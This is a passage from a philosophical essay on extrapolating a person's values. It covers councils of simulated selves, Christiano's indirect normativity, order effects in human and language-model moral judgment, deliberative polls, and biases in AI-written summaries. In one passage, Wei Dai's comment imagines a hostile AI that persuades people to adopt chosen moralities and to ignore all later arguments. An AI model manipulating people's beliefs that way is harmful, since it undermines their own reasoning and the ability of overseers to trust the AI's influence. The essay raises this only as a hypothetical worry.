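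In the same reply, Yudkowsky suggests that the reflector need not live any of the lives. It could study an abstract model of them and judge them by the person's present values, without having to forget anything. He also questions whether having lived a life makes someone the best judge of it, since a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin was an excellent idea. This is a good objection to Sobel's reliance on experience, though present values can also be too narrow. Yudkowsky admits that he has no good idea how something could evaluate conscious experiences without being conscious itself.

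A more modest standard would require the reflector to know only what a person can know. Norlin observes that Rosati's objections apply to accounts on which the reflector knows everything about her options, and that Rosati might accept a more limited account. Rosati describes a person who is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. An ordinary person can meet that standard, but someone must then choose among the available information.

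### A council of partly informed selves

Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest replacing the single reflector with a parliament, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate many versions of a person, starting from different times in her life and following different paths. Some of these versions would form the parliament and settle their disagreements by voting and making trades. Ana's parliament might include an Ana who had studied birds for ten years, another who had worked in a slaughterhouse, and a third who had never eaten meat. None of them would have to forget anything or appreciate every life.

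Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that the council doesn't avoid Sobel's worry about a reflector who thinks the actual person would be better off dead. They also accept that no member could compare her life with all the others, and that choosing members at random might produce "a vote by the mad" if most paths led to insanity. If the simulations were detailed enough, they might be people, and the AI would have duties towards them. A reader objects that few people think voting settles how to weigh one person's interests against another's, so it is unclear why it should settle how to weigh the interests of one person's possible selves.

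The council saves less work than it appears to. Suppose twenty Anas split the thousand arguments, taking fifty each. Each has 1,225 pairs to compare, which takes her about five weeks. But together they cover only 24,500 pairs, or about 5% of the total, because nobody compares an argument in one member's share with an argument in another's. Covering every pair with shares of fifty would take at least 408 members. They would then have to explain their findings to one another, and most votes would rest on other members' reports.

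Its main advantage is that it leaves the disagreements visible. If the Ana from the slaughterhouse and the Ana who studied birds reach opposite conclusions, the actual Ana can ask each why, and both are similar enough to her to explain their reasons.

### Access on demand

Another approach is to give the reflector no particular information or arguments and let her look things up. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, proposed a goal for an AI that works roughly this way. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarizes it, we make a mathematical model of one human brain and specify an imagined environment, with a powerful computer, in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on what is good. Whatever scoring of outcomes the person finally settles on becomes the AI's goal.

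This solves the problem of definition. The goal is whatever this person concludes in this environment, so nobody has to say what "all the arguments" are. The summary compares the person's conclusion to the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2<sup>100</sup>, which is definite although nobody can calculate it. The AI would have to estimate the conclusion, as one would estimate that number. Christiano did not think his proposal was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but he offered it as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

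*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that the proposal leaves the extrapolation to a simulated human and doesn't explain how anyone's values should be extrapolated. It favours working out the procedure by which people actually make decisions, improving that procedure by its own criteria, and giving the AI the result. This would be more informative if it succeeded, but people's decision procedures conflict with one another, so someone would have to decide which criteria take priority. Christiano's defender can say that a person with centuries to think is better placed to decide this than researchers with a deadline.

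More time helps only up to a point. Three hundred years of full-time work is 624,000 hours. That is enough to compare every pair of a thousand arguments seven times, but only about 2% of the time needed to compare every group of three. The person would also change a good deal in three centuries, and nobody knows how a human mind would cope with that much solitary thought. If she used the computer to enlarge her mind, she might end up as different from the original person as the reflector with the salt crystals is.

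With access on demand, what Ana learns also depends on what she thinks to ask. If she is sure that stunning never fails, she has no reason to look up the failure rate, and could spend a century on moral theory without finding it. The computer can't show her what she has missed, because choosing what to show her means choosing her inputs for her. Someone who disagrees with Ana could help by adding questions to her list without supplying the answers. A farmer might have her look up what a small farm earns, and an animal charity might have her look up how often stunning fails. If each of them chose ten questions and she spent an hour on each, she would still have 130 of her 150 hours for her own questions.

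## Deciding the order of presentation

Suppose the farmer and the animal charity have each given Ana ten questions to look up. She plans to answer all twenty, but the answers she reads first may affect how she reacts to the others.

### Marcello's objection

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *The Meaning of Right* ties rightness to an enormous calculation in people's heads that nobody could write down. The calculation covers whether a child survives, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else, including the arguments that would sway a person who heard them. Someone's present values therefore approximate the values they would have after hearing every argument, "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent".

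A reader called Marcello replied that it might not be coherent, even for one person. Yudkowsky thinks evolution left people with a jumble of separate desires, and Marcello saw no reason to expect a jumble to behave like arithmetic. The order in which people heard the arguments, or their mood at the time, could influence "which of the arguments you came to trust". Which of two conflicting feelings prevailed might depend on whether the person had just had a cup of coffee. Marcello asked what to do if a person could reach several conclusions, or never settle on one. He also doubted that imagining a perfectly consistent version of the person would avoid the problem, because deciding how that version should treat the conflicting feelings would require many moral judgments.

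Yudkowsky answered that an AI should "act where coherence exists and not act where it doesn't". If Ana would condemn tormenting cats whatever she read first, the AI could act on that. It would not act on her view of chicken if that view depended on the order of her reading.

Another reader, Wei Dai, questioned whether there would be any coherence to act on. He imagined a hostile AI that persuades one person to adopt a certain morality and ignore all later arguments, then does the same to someone else with a different morality. Yudkowsky suggested that most people would at least agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips. Dai replied that they hadn't yet heard the argument that would make them want it. He added that even if most orders of presentation led to similar conclusions, this might be an accident, because human minds did not develop to hear every possible argument. The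 shared conclusion might also horrify us now.

Nobody has produced an argument as powerful as the ones Dai imagines, so it is hard to know how seriously to take them. His last point is more troubling, because it applies even if Yudkowsky is right about coherence. If different orders led to the same conclusion, that would show that the order didn't matter, but not that the conclusion was good.

About ten years later, a reader who writes as orthonormal offered a more modest defence of Yudkowsky's idea. In it, a thousand copies of Paul Christiano live comfortably together and discuss what an AI should do, and the AI acts once a large majority favours a plan. Orthonormal accepted that slightly different versions of this arrangement could produce very different plans, but would be fairly happy with one drawn at random. This seems reasonable if the AI is choosing among many futures that people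 would love. It helps Ana less, because she has a yes-or-no question. If half the versions of her reflection approved of buying chicken and half didn't, a random draw would be no better than tossing a coin.

Books and experiences raise the same problem as arguments. Ana might spend a year raising hens and then read the theory that we have duties only to beings who can make agreements, or she might do the same things in the reverse order. If she already loved her hens, she might read the theory looking for its mistake, and if she already believed the theory, she might never grow attached to the hens. Many people's values develop like this. Someone moves to a new city with a partner, reads the partner's books, makes friends with the partner's friends, and ends up with political views that would once have seemed strange.

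Letting Ana choose the order wouldn't necessarily help, because her choice might depend on the weather or on what she had read that week. If we asked her which of her possible choices best represented her, her answer might depend on the same things.

### When order should make no difference

For someone who reasons perfectly about evidence, the order doesn't matter. Suppose Ana's credence that buying chicken is permissible is 0.5, meaning that she thinks it as likely as not. We can express this as odds, the credence that buying is permissible divided by the credence that it isn't, so she starts with odds of 1. The strength of an argument is how many times more likely she would be to meet an argument this good if buying were permissible than if it weren't. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs on new evidence, then gives

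new odds = old odds × strength of the argument.

Suppose the argument that her purchase pays for severe suffering has a strength of 1/3, and the argument that a single purchase changes nothing has a strength of 2. If her odds start at 1 and she hears the arguments in that order, her odds become 1 × 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, a credence of 0.40. If she hears the second argument first, they become 1 × 2 × 1/3, which is also 2/3.

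Bayes's rule still gives the same result in any order when arguments overlap. Suppose two arguments against buying chicken rest on the same survey of lame birds, and each has a strength of 1/3 if she hears it alone. Whichever she hears first lowers her credence from 0.5 to 0.25, and the other adds nothing. How strong each argument seems depends on its position, but she ends at 0.25 either way.

Some other rules for revising beliefs are sensitive to order. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed one for evidence that leaves a person unsure what they have seen. Suppose Ana watches a dark, blurry clip of a shed and becomes 80% confident that most of the birds are lame. A second clip then leaves her 40% confident. If we treat these two figures as the evidence and apply them in turn, the last one always sets her final confidence, so she ends at 40% in this order and at 80% if we reverse it.

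Each of Ana's confidence figures depends on what she believed before watching the clip, as well as on the clip itself. If she began at 50%, the first clip multiplied her odds by 4, and the second divided them by 6. Applying those changes in either order gives 40%. So a package should record how much each item changed her odds, as well as how confident she was after it.

A subjectivist may object that moral arguments aren't evidence of anything. On that view, Bayes's rule only models someone who gives each argument a fixed weight. The rule is still useful because it shows how someone must fail to follow it for order to matter.

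### When a leaning changes the weight

Suppose Ana counts any argument against her current leaning at half its strength. Strengths are ratios that combine by multiplying, so half an argument's strength is the square root of its ratio. She has no leaning at first, so she counts the first argument in full.

If she hears about the suffering first, her credence falls to 0.25 and she leans against buying. The argument that one purchase changes nothing then counts as √2, or about 1.41, instead of 2, so her final odds are 1/3 × 1.41, or about 0.47. If she hears that argument first, she leans towards buying, and the argument about suffering counts as about 0.58 instead of 1/3. Her final odds are then about 1.15.

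| First argument | Credence after the first | After both, by Bayes's rule | After both, discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her purchase pays for suffering | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| One purchase changes nothing | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

With the same two arguments, she ends up thinking that buying chicken is probably wrong in one case and probably permissible in the other.

Order matters here because Ana started with no leaning. If she had started at 0.95, neither argument would have changed which way she leaned. She would have discounted the argument about suffering in both orders and ended at 0.96 each time, when by Bayes's rule she should have ended at 0.93. Comparing the two orders would not reveal that the arguments had made her more confident when they should have made her less confident.

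Order can also matter for someone who doesn't discount anything. In the earlier model of reflective equilibrium, one argument led Ana to the equal-suffering principle and the other led her to the agreement principle, while hearing both at once produced a tie. If she hears the argument about human suffering first, she adopts the equal-suffering principle and revises her judgments to match it. She then hears Kant's argument, which removes one objection to the agreement principle. But that principle now conflicts with her revised judgments, so in the model she keeps the equal-suffering principle. If she hears Kant's argument first, she keeps the agreement principle for the same reason.

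### Order effects in people

Eric Schwitzgebel, one of the philosophers who studied the effect of ethics classes on meat-eating, has also studied how order affects moral judgment. He and the psychologist Fiery Cushman used the well-known pair of cases called the trolley problem. In the Switch case, as Schwitzgebel describes it in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and you can divert it onto a side-track where it will kill one. In the Push case, you can save the five only by pushing someone into its path. Many people accept killing one person in Switch but not in Push.

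Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave trolley cases such as Switch and Push in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. They also tested cases about moral luck, such as drunk driving that does or doesn't kill someone, and cases comparing harming a person with failing to help. People were more likely to judge Switch and Push alike if they saw Push first. Order affected judgments of Switch more than judgments of Push, which suggests that people who had just condemned the pushing became less comfortable with the switch. Philosophers were as sensitive to order as the other two groups.

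This counted against what Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments (guest post)* calls the expertise defence. Experiments had already shown that ordinary people's reactions to philosophical cases vary with irrelevant details. Philosophers could reply that training might make their own reactions steadier, and until then hardly anyone had tested this.

Three years later, Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave philosophers a better chance to resist. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 104 of whom were professors specializing in ethics, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. They made half the participants wait at least fifteen seconds after reading each case and asked them to use the time to think about both sides and how they would respond to different versions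 of the case.

The participants also chose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 800 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving no one. Other participants read the same options described by how many people would die, a change of wording like the one in the lung cancer experiment.

Order and wording both substantially affected philosophers, and no less than they affected the other academics. The effects were no smaller among people who were in the reflection group, already knew the cases, said they'd had a stable opinion beforehand, or claimed expertise on these questions.

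The ethics professors' results count against the idea that knowing a subject well is enough to protect someone from order effects, even though fifteen seconds is very little time to reflect and Ana has a year. Opinions about the trolley problem may also be easier to shift than most, since it is famous for dividing people.

Some critics think that experiments like these partly measure learning. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood pointed out in 2017 that a person can reasonably change their mind about one case after thinking about another. Someone who judges Switch after seeing Push has considered one more case than someone who judges it first, so their answers could differ even if they would agree after seeing both cases. If we counted every change of this kind as a sign of unreliability, we would also have to distrust memory, testimony and ordinary deliberation.

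This is a good objection to using judgments of individual cases as evidence of path dependence, at least when the people judging are new to the cases. It is less convincing for ethics professors, because they had presumably known both cases for years and seeing Push first would at most have reminded them of something.

A better test is what people think after seeing all the cases. In the 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman then asked about general principles, including the doctrine of the double effect, which says that it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect. Everyone had seen the same cases by then, yet philosophers' support for the doctrine depended on the order in which they had seen them. This looks like real path dependence, though the overall pattern was mixed. Order also affected philosophers' support for a principle about moral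 luck but not for one distinguishing acts from omissions, and the reverse was true of non-philosophers.

The participants had also given a verdict on each case as they went along, and may have chosen principles that fitted those verdicts. If so, a reflector who gave no verdicts until the end might be less sensitive to order. Ana could test this on herself by keeping notes on each argument without recording which way she leans.

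Marcello's worry about mood has some support too. In their second paper, Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention an experiment in which the smell of a household cleaner affected philosophers' moral judgments about as much as other people's, but in a different direction.

### Order effects in language models

If an AI had to predict what Ana would conclude, any sensitivity it had to order could affect the prediction. Researchers have found several kinds of order sensitivity in large language models.

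*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asks a model which of two situations is morally worse. The researchers present every pair in both orders, because earlier work had shown that models can favour an option for its position. Horne and Livengood's objection doesn't apply, because the model has both descriptions before it answers and so can't have learned more in one order than in the other. If the model always picks the first situation, its two answers cancel out and the researchers can conclude that it has no stable preference. The paper leaves open whether order and wording affect models more than people.

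*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests on everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Small edits to the text made little difference. The models changed whom they blamed when the story was told from another person's point of view, or when the researchers asked for the answer differently, for example by having the model explain itself before its verdict instead of afterwards. Most of the instability was in cases that were already close. This fits the arithmetic for Ana, whose conclusion depended on order when she started at 0.5 but not when she started at 0.95.

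The reasons given for a verdict can also depend on whether they come before or after it. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) used 640 versions of a dilemma about whom to save, varying people's age, sex, fitness and social status. Models that reasoned before deciding tended to appeal to duties, while models that decided first tended to justify the decision by its consequences. We should therefore be cautious about a reflector's explanation if its conclusion came first.

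Marcello's worry about mood also has a rough parallel in language models. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), researchers put unrelated text in front of moral questions. Compared with neutral text, negative text made the models less likely to choose the kinder option, and positive text made them more likely to choose it. Models may not have moods, but something similar could happen if Ana's simulated reading about chicken followed a long file about a war.

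### Choosing among the remedies

The simplest remedy is to shuffle the items. If nobody picks the order, the farmer and the charity can't compete to go first. But Ana's conclusion still depends on the order she gets. In the example with discounting, she would have an even chance of ending at 0.32 or 0.54. Even averaging over both orders would give 0.43, rather than the 0.40 that Bayes's rule gives.

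Shuffling also favors whoever supplies the most items. If seven of the twenty are versions of the same argument against buying chicken, she has a 35% chance of reading one of them first. Shuffling can also separate an argument from its reply. We could keep every reply after its argument and shuffle the rest, but that would still leave an enormous number of orders.

Rereading the material helps if Ana couldn't see the importance of the early items until she had read the later ones, but not if her leaning is the problem. On a second reading she would still discount whatever opposed the view she had reached, so if she replaced each argument's old weight with a new one, she would stay at 0.32 or 0.54. If she mistakenly counted each argument again on every reading, three readings would take her to about 0.09 or 0.61, depending on the order.

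She could instead judge the strength of each argument separately, as if she had heard nothing else, and then combine the results. This would give 0.40 in the example, because she would have no leaning when she judged each one. It would fail for the two arguments that rest on the same survey, since multiplying 1/3 by 1/3 would take her to 0.10 when the right answer is 0.25. She would first have to check which arguments overlap.

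An AI that could simulate Ana could run many copies of her, each reading the items in a different order. Twenty items have about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible orders, far too many to try, but the AI could sample them as a pollster samples people. With a thousand randomly chosen orders, it could estimate the share of copies who approve of buying chicken to within about three percentage points. If each copy spent 150 hours, that would take 150,000 hours, or about 72 years of full-time work, though a fast computer may be able to simulate that quickly. A sample this size would probably miss a conclusion that only one order in a million produces.

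Even two copies would be useful if the second read everything in the reverse order. With twenty items, the two would between them see all 190 pairs in both orders. If they agreed, this would be some evidence that order didn't matter, though they might agree by luck. If they disagreed, they could compare notes to find where their views began to differ.

The AI must also decide what to do when the copies disagree. Yudkowsky's rule is to keep only what they share. If this meant agreement across every possible order, hardly anything might survive. Even if only one order in a trillion led to a bizarre conclusion, about 2.4 million orders would lead to it. Requiring, say, 95% of the copies to agree would be more practical, but someone would have to choose the threshold.

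One reader of *The Meaning of Right* suggested weighting each end point by the share of starting points and orders that lead to it. This avoids a threshold and uses more of the information, but the shares depend on the choices of whoever filled the package. Adding five more versions of the argument about suffering would make more orders begin with it, and the conclusion it favours could gain weight even though Ana had learned nothing new. The same reader worried that a long process of reflection might never settle, which would leave no end points to weigh.

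Doing nothing isn't neutral either. Another reader asked whether "not act" means anything for an AI with no rivals, since whatever it allows to happen is partly its doing. If Ana's copies disagree about chicken and the AI does nothing, she keeps buying it, which half of them think is wrong. An AI that followed Yudkowsky's rule would need a separate reason to treat current practice as the default.

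It would be better to show Ana the disagreement, as with the council of partly informed selves. Each copy's account should include what it read first and which argument seemed decisive. She might recognize that one copy had dismissed the farmer too quickly because of something it had read the day before. But she would have to read one of the two accounts first, so the order could still influence her.

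## Using prepared summaries instead of the full material

A thousand copies of Ana could each read the material in a different order, but each copy would still have only 150 hours. At ten minutes a pair, that is enough to compare every pair among about 42 arguments. Summaries would let her cover more. Suppose someone sorts a thousand arguments into twenty families and writes one page on each family. Ana can read the twenty pages in an hour and compare all 190 pairs of families in about 32 hours. But she has to trust that person's judgment about which arguments belong together and which version of each can represent the rest.

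### What a curator decides

The curator, who writes the summaries, chooses which positions to include. If one section defends giving up chicken and another defends buying it as usual, Ana might never read the view that it is acceptable to eat birds that lived well and died painlessly. The curator also chooses the wording. A defender of the agreement principle might write that duties arise among beings who can bind themselves to rules, while a critic might write that it protects only those who can bargain. A view looks more serious if it gets three pages instead of half a page, or if its defenders get to answer every objection.

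The level of detail can matter just as much, and readers are less likely to notice it. Suppose Ana buys one chicken a week from the farm in the video, where stunning fails for one bird in a hundred and three in a hundred are lame. Her shop orders another box of twenty chickens each time it sells twenty. Two honest curators who aren't trying to persuade her describe the effects of her shopping.

| | First summary | Second summary |
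|---|---|---|
| Effect on the shop's orders | On average, one more bird for each chicken she buys | No change 19 times out of 20 |
| Lame birds | One or two more each year | About a 2% chance that a given purchase adds any |
| Failed stunning | One more bird every two years | About a 1% chance that a given purchase adds any |

Both columns follow from the same facts. One purchase in twenty triggers an order for twenty birds, so the average is one bird per purchase. After reading the first summary, Ana concludes that she pays for severe suffering every year, and she stops buying chicken. After reading the second, she concludes that today's lunch almost certainly hurts no bird, so it doesn't break her rule. Both summaries could also give the same three moral theories a page each, with one objection to each, and a fact-checker would find no mistake in either.

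### How deliberative polls inform people

Political scientists face the curator's problem when they run deliberative polls, which estimate what the public would think about an issue if people had time to learn about it and discuss it. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. Organizers survey a random sample of people, bring them together, usually for a long weekend, and then ask the same questions again. Before participants see the briefing materials, an advisory committee whose members disagree about the topic checks them for balance and accuracy.

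At the event, participants discuss the arguments for and against each proposal in small groups. Trained moderators run the discussions without revealing their own opinions. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts with opposing views. Participants don't vote or try to reach a consensus, and they give their final opinions in a confidential questionnaire, which reduces the pressure to go along with the group.

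In September 2019, a poll called America in One Room brought 526 registered voters to Dallas to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Their briefing gave the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against 47 proposals, and experts with opposing perspectives vetted it. According to *America in One Room*, an account by Helena, which hosted the event, the briefing was 60 pages long, so the arguments for and against each proposal together averaged little more than a page.

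A comparison group of 844 people answered the same questions without the briefing or the event, and their opinions barely changed. The table shows how the participants' average opinions changed on some of the proposals, on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Resettle fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 |
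| Make undocumented immigrants leave before applying to return | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.9 → 5.3 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.2 → 6.2 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 |
| Repeal the estate tax | 3.3 → 3.3 | 5.7 → 5.4 |

The two parties had been far apart on 26 of the 47 proposals, and they moved closer on 22 of these. Some movement was expected, because people who start at 0 or 10 can only move inwards. But the same was true of the comparison group, and the parties moved significantly more than that group did on 20 of the 26 proposals.

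Participants became more sympathetic to immigrants and refugees, although Fishkin and colleagues say they made every effort to balance the materials. This doesn't show that the briefing was slanted, since a balanced briefing should change people's minds when the arguments on one side are better or less familiar. Support for a higher minimum wage and bonds for newborns also fell, which would be hard to explain if the briefing had a general left-wing slant. But everyone in Dallas received the same briefing, so we can't tell how much an equally careful one by different writers would have changed their views.

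The estate tax result suggests that even a survey question can work as a summary. In the earlier experiment on inequality, support for raising this tax tripled when people learned how few estates pay it, but in Dallas opinions hardly moved. Participants in Dallas may have already learned the decisive fact from the first questionnaire, where the question described the tax as applying to individuals worth at least $11 million.

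### The briefing, the discussion and the setting

Over the weekend, participants in Dallas read a briefing, questioned experts, talked with strangers and had reason to think their opinions mattered. Comparing them with people who stayed at home can't show which of these changed their minds.

J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* describes a 2002 experiment near New Haven, Connecticut, that separated the effect of briefings from the effect of the sessions that followed. All 133 participants received briefings on two local issues, an airport expansion and a plan to share property tax revenue. Half of the groups, chosen at random, discussed the airport first, and the others started with the tax plan. After the first session, people who had discussed the tax plan had changed their opinions of it greatly, while people who had only been briefed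 on it had not. The effect on opinions about the airport was smaller, probably because participants already knew a lot about it. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport in the past year and mentioned the tax plan seven times. Each session combined small-group discussion with an expert panel, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two mattered more.

A larger experiment in Tanzania gave a similar result. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, surveyed 2,000 adults about how the country should use its newly discovered natural gas. They invited some participants to watch educational videos, and some of that group to spend two more days in discussions and question sessions with experts. Both groups learned about the same amount, but only the group that deliberated changed its opinions significantly. The Center for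 Global Development's *Tanzania Poll Results* reports that selling the gas to pay for public services, rather than using it to make electricity cheap, had the support of 62% of people who received nothing, 65% of those who only saw the videos, and 76% of those who also deliberated.

Sandefur and colleagues found little sign of social pressure, a possible explanation for results like these. They randomly assigned participants and facilitators to small groups, and the groups did not drift towards the views of their facilitator or their initial majority.

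An Australian citizens' jury on an environmental issue gave the opposite result. According to *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, jurors' attitudes changed more while they were receiving information than during the formal discussion. The information phase involved much private reflection, which may explain the difference. A summary may do more for people who expect to use it than for people who watch a video and go home, for whom it may do little. If so, Ana should have a task to do with her summaries, such as writing questions for the farmer and the animal charity.

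Fishkin and colleagues give another reason not to simply hand out information, since doing so can backfire and make partisans hold their views more firmly. The larger experiments described earlier found hardly any backfire, so this is a weaker reason than the New Haven and Tanzanian results.

The Dallas event also did more than inform people. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* reports that participants voted differently from the comparison group a year later, and attributes this to their greater engagement with politics. An imagined reflector might not need encouragement to engage, but a real person who stops reading after a few pages does.

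### Who chooses the experts

In a citizens' assembly, a representative group of people hears evidence over several weekends and then votes on recommendations. Members of Climate Assembly UK met over six weekends in 2020 and heard from 47 speakers, according to Carbon Brief's *How the ‘climate assembly’ says the UK should reach net-zero*.

Climate Assembly UK's *Speakers* explains how the organizers chose speakers. Four "expert leads" identified the main questions on each topic, planned the panels and suggested speakers on the advice of academics. They revised their plans after comments from others, including an advisory panel of organizations with different political outlooks. The advisory panel also commented on the written briefings and the questions that assembly members would answer.

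Net Zero Watch, a group that campaigns against British climate policy, criticized these checks because the expert leads had selected the advisory and academic panels as well as the speakers. A check on the choice of speakers is weaker than it looks if the same people choose both the speakers and the checkers. CAST (2021), a British research centre on climate change and society, objected that experts had written most of the recommendations before the discussions. Members then assessed them or voted on them, which strongly shaped what they could propose. Similarly, a curator who asked Ana to choose among three welfare labels for chicken would have left out the option of not buying any.

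Participants could choose the experts themselves. *Generative learning*, a set of standards from Involve, a British charity that helps run assemblies, includes letting members select at least some of the evidence or witnesses. But *Choosing Expert Speakers* (2017), from the Australian foundation newDemocracy, warns that people tend to want experts who confirm their views, and that at the start they "don't know what they don't know". Ana had the same problem when she could look up anything she liked. The foundation's solution is to give participants baseline information and have them hear from interested groups before they choose.

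Preparing evidence can also be messy. In the Scottish Government's *Scotland's Climate Assembly*, someone who produced evidence for the assembly describes the first meetings as "very chaotic", without a clear idea of what members would ask for. Readers could not tell this from a finished briefing. *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics* (2022), a review of 23 such bodies, recommends that organizers report openly how they find and select witnesses.

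### Summaries written by AI

A language model could write Ana's summaries in seconds. The best-known experiment on AI and public deliberation used the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which a team led from Google DeepMind presented in 2024. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts many statements for the group, perhaps 32. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a simulated election picks the winner. People then criticize the winning statement, and the system revises it using their comments.

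*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and that the groups were less divided afterwards. The system at first weighted majority and minority views in proportion to how many people held them, but gave minority views extra weight after the criticisms.

These results don't show that the system could write a good summary for Ana, because it looks for common ground and she needs to understand a disagreement. The animal charity and the poultry association could both endorse the statement that farmers should avoid causing birds unnecessary pain, which leaves out their disagreement. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that seeking endorsement from large groups could produce bland statements, and that the original design did not assess the quality of the information people contributed.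 Weighting views by how many people hold them would also be a mistake in her case, because the number of people who eat chicken isn't evidence that eating it is permissible.

The second model could be more useful to a curator. It could predict whether people who hold a view would accept a summary of it, so that the curator could improve a draft before asking them.

*Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediators also don't save participants any reading, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. Ana's representative would have to predict how she would respond to arguments she had never read. That would bring back the problem of extrapolating her views, which summaries were supposed to make less pressing.

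Language models also make mistakes when they summarize evidence. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. It looked for three ways a summary can broaden a finding: dropping the numbers and describing a whole category, putting a past result in the present tense, or turning a result into a recommendation. For example, a curator might report that lame chickens in one experiment ate more of the feed containing a painkiller, and a model might shorten this to "chickens treat their own pain".

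The models also summarized 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. The table shows how many of the summaries contained such a conclusion.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking language models for accurate summaries made most of them worse. In their comparison of summaries of full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher for the models than for expert human writers. They counted any broadening as an error without judging whether the evidence justified it. That is the right test for a summary, but it may exaggerate how often the models misled anyone. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, and developers have since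 replaced them, so the exact rates are out of date.

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that the summarizers built into some web browsers are mostly accurate and often reduce an article's political slant. However, articles against Republicans were less likely to get a neutral summary than articles against Democrats.

*When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) tested models on a task closer to Ana's, combining several articles. The researchers gave models equal numbers of left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles and classified the summaries. They expected a third of the summaries to be centrist, but only 4% to 22% were, depending on the model. Arguably, a fair summary of balanced articles would almost always read as centrist, and by that standard the models did even worse. If the same thing happened with Ana's material, the view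 that people may eat birds that lived well could be missing from the summary even though the curator had supplied it.

### A standard for fair summaries

The evidence suggests four requirements for prepared summaries: people who hold a view accept the summary of it, the curator lists any omissions, readers can open the sources, and rival curators write separate versions.

To check that a summary of a view is fair, the curator should ask people who hold the view as well as readers. The Stanford Woods Institute reports that participants in deliberative polls rate the briefing materials and experts very highly, but someone new to a view can't judge whether its best argument is missing, as the people who hold it can. Those people might also insist on flattering errors, so the curator should give each view the same length and check the factual claims separately. The people who make an objection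 should likewise check that it is stated fairly. Some views have no organization to speak for them, so the curator would have to find individuals who hold them.

A curator can't list everything a summary omits, but can list each item that someone asked for and didn't get, with a one-line reason. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) has a checklist that would help people decide what to ask for. It covers picking only the facts that support one account, omitting background that readers need to understand an event, and dwelling on one side's successes or the other's failures.

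Opening every source takes time, so Ana should check a random sample of claims. Suppose a summary contains forty factual claims and four of them are broader than their sources. If she checks five, she has a 43% chance of catching at least one, and if she checks ten, she has a 70% chance. Some organizers already make such checks possible. *Results of America in One Room*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, includes the briefing materials, detailed results and a methods report for a later event on democratic reform.

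Comparing summaries by rival curators makes omissions easier to spot, and facts that both include are probably safe to rely on. But the charity and the poultry association might both leave out slaughterhouse workers, so Ana would benefit from a third summary by someone with no stake in the answer. Reading three twelve-page summaries would take her about two hours.

Both summaries of Ana's shopping would pass the acceptance test, because both describe every moral view fairly. Checking the sources wouldn't help either, since all the figures are right. The lists of omissions would help if the curators had read each other's drafts. The first curator would then have to list the chance that a single purchase changes nothing, and the second would have to list the yearly totals. Reading both summaries, Ana could see that they describe the same birds. She would then have to decide whether her rule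 against causing suffering applies to each purchase or to her habit of buying chicken, a question missing from both summaries.

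## Excluding material that persuades without informing

Each summary of Ana's shopping would have swayed her by leaving something out. Other material might sway her without telling her anything, and accounts of extrapolated volition need some way to exclude it. A page on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and human reasoning, describes someone with time to consider more arguments, "so long as the arguments weren't hacking my brain". This condition matters if a superintelligent AI is working out everything that would change a person's mind. That might include a pattern of rotating spirals that takes over a human brain, and nobody thinks the spirals would reveal what the person values.

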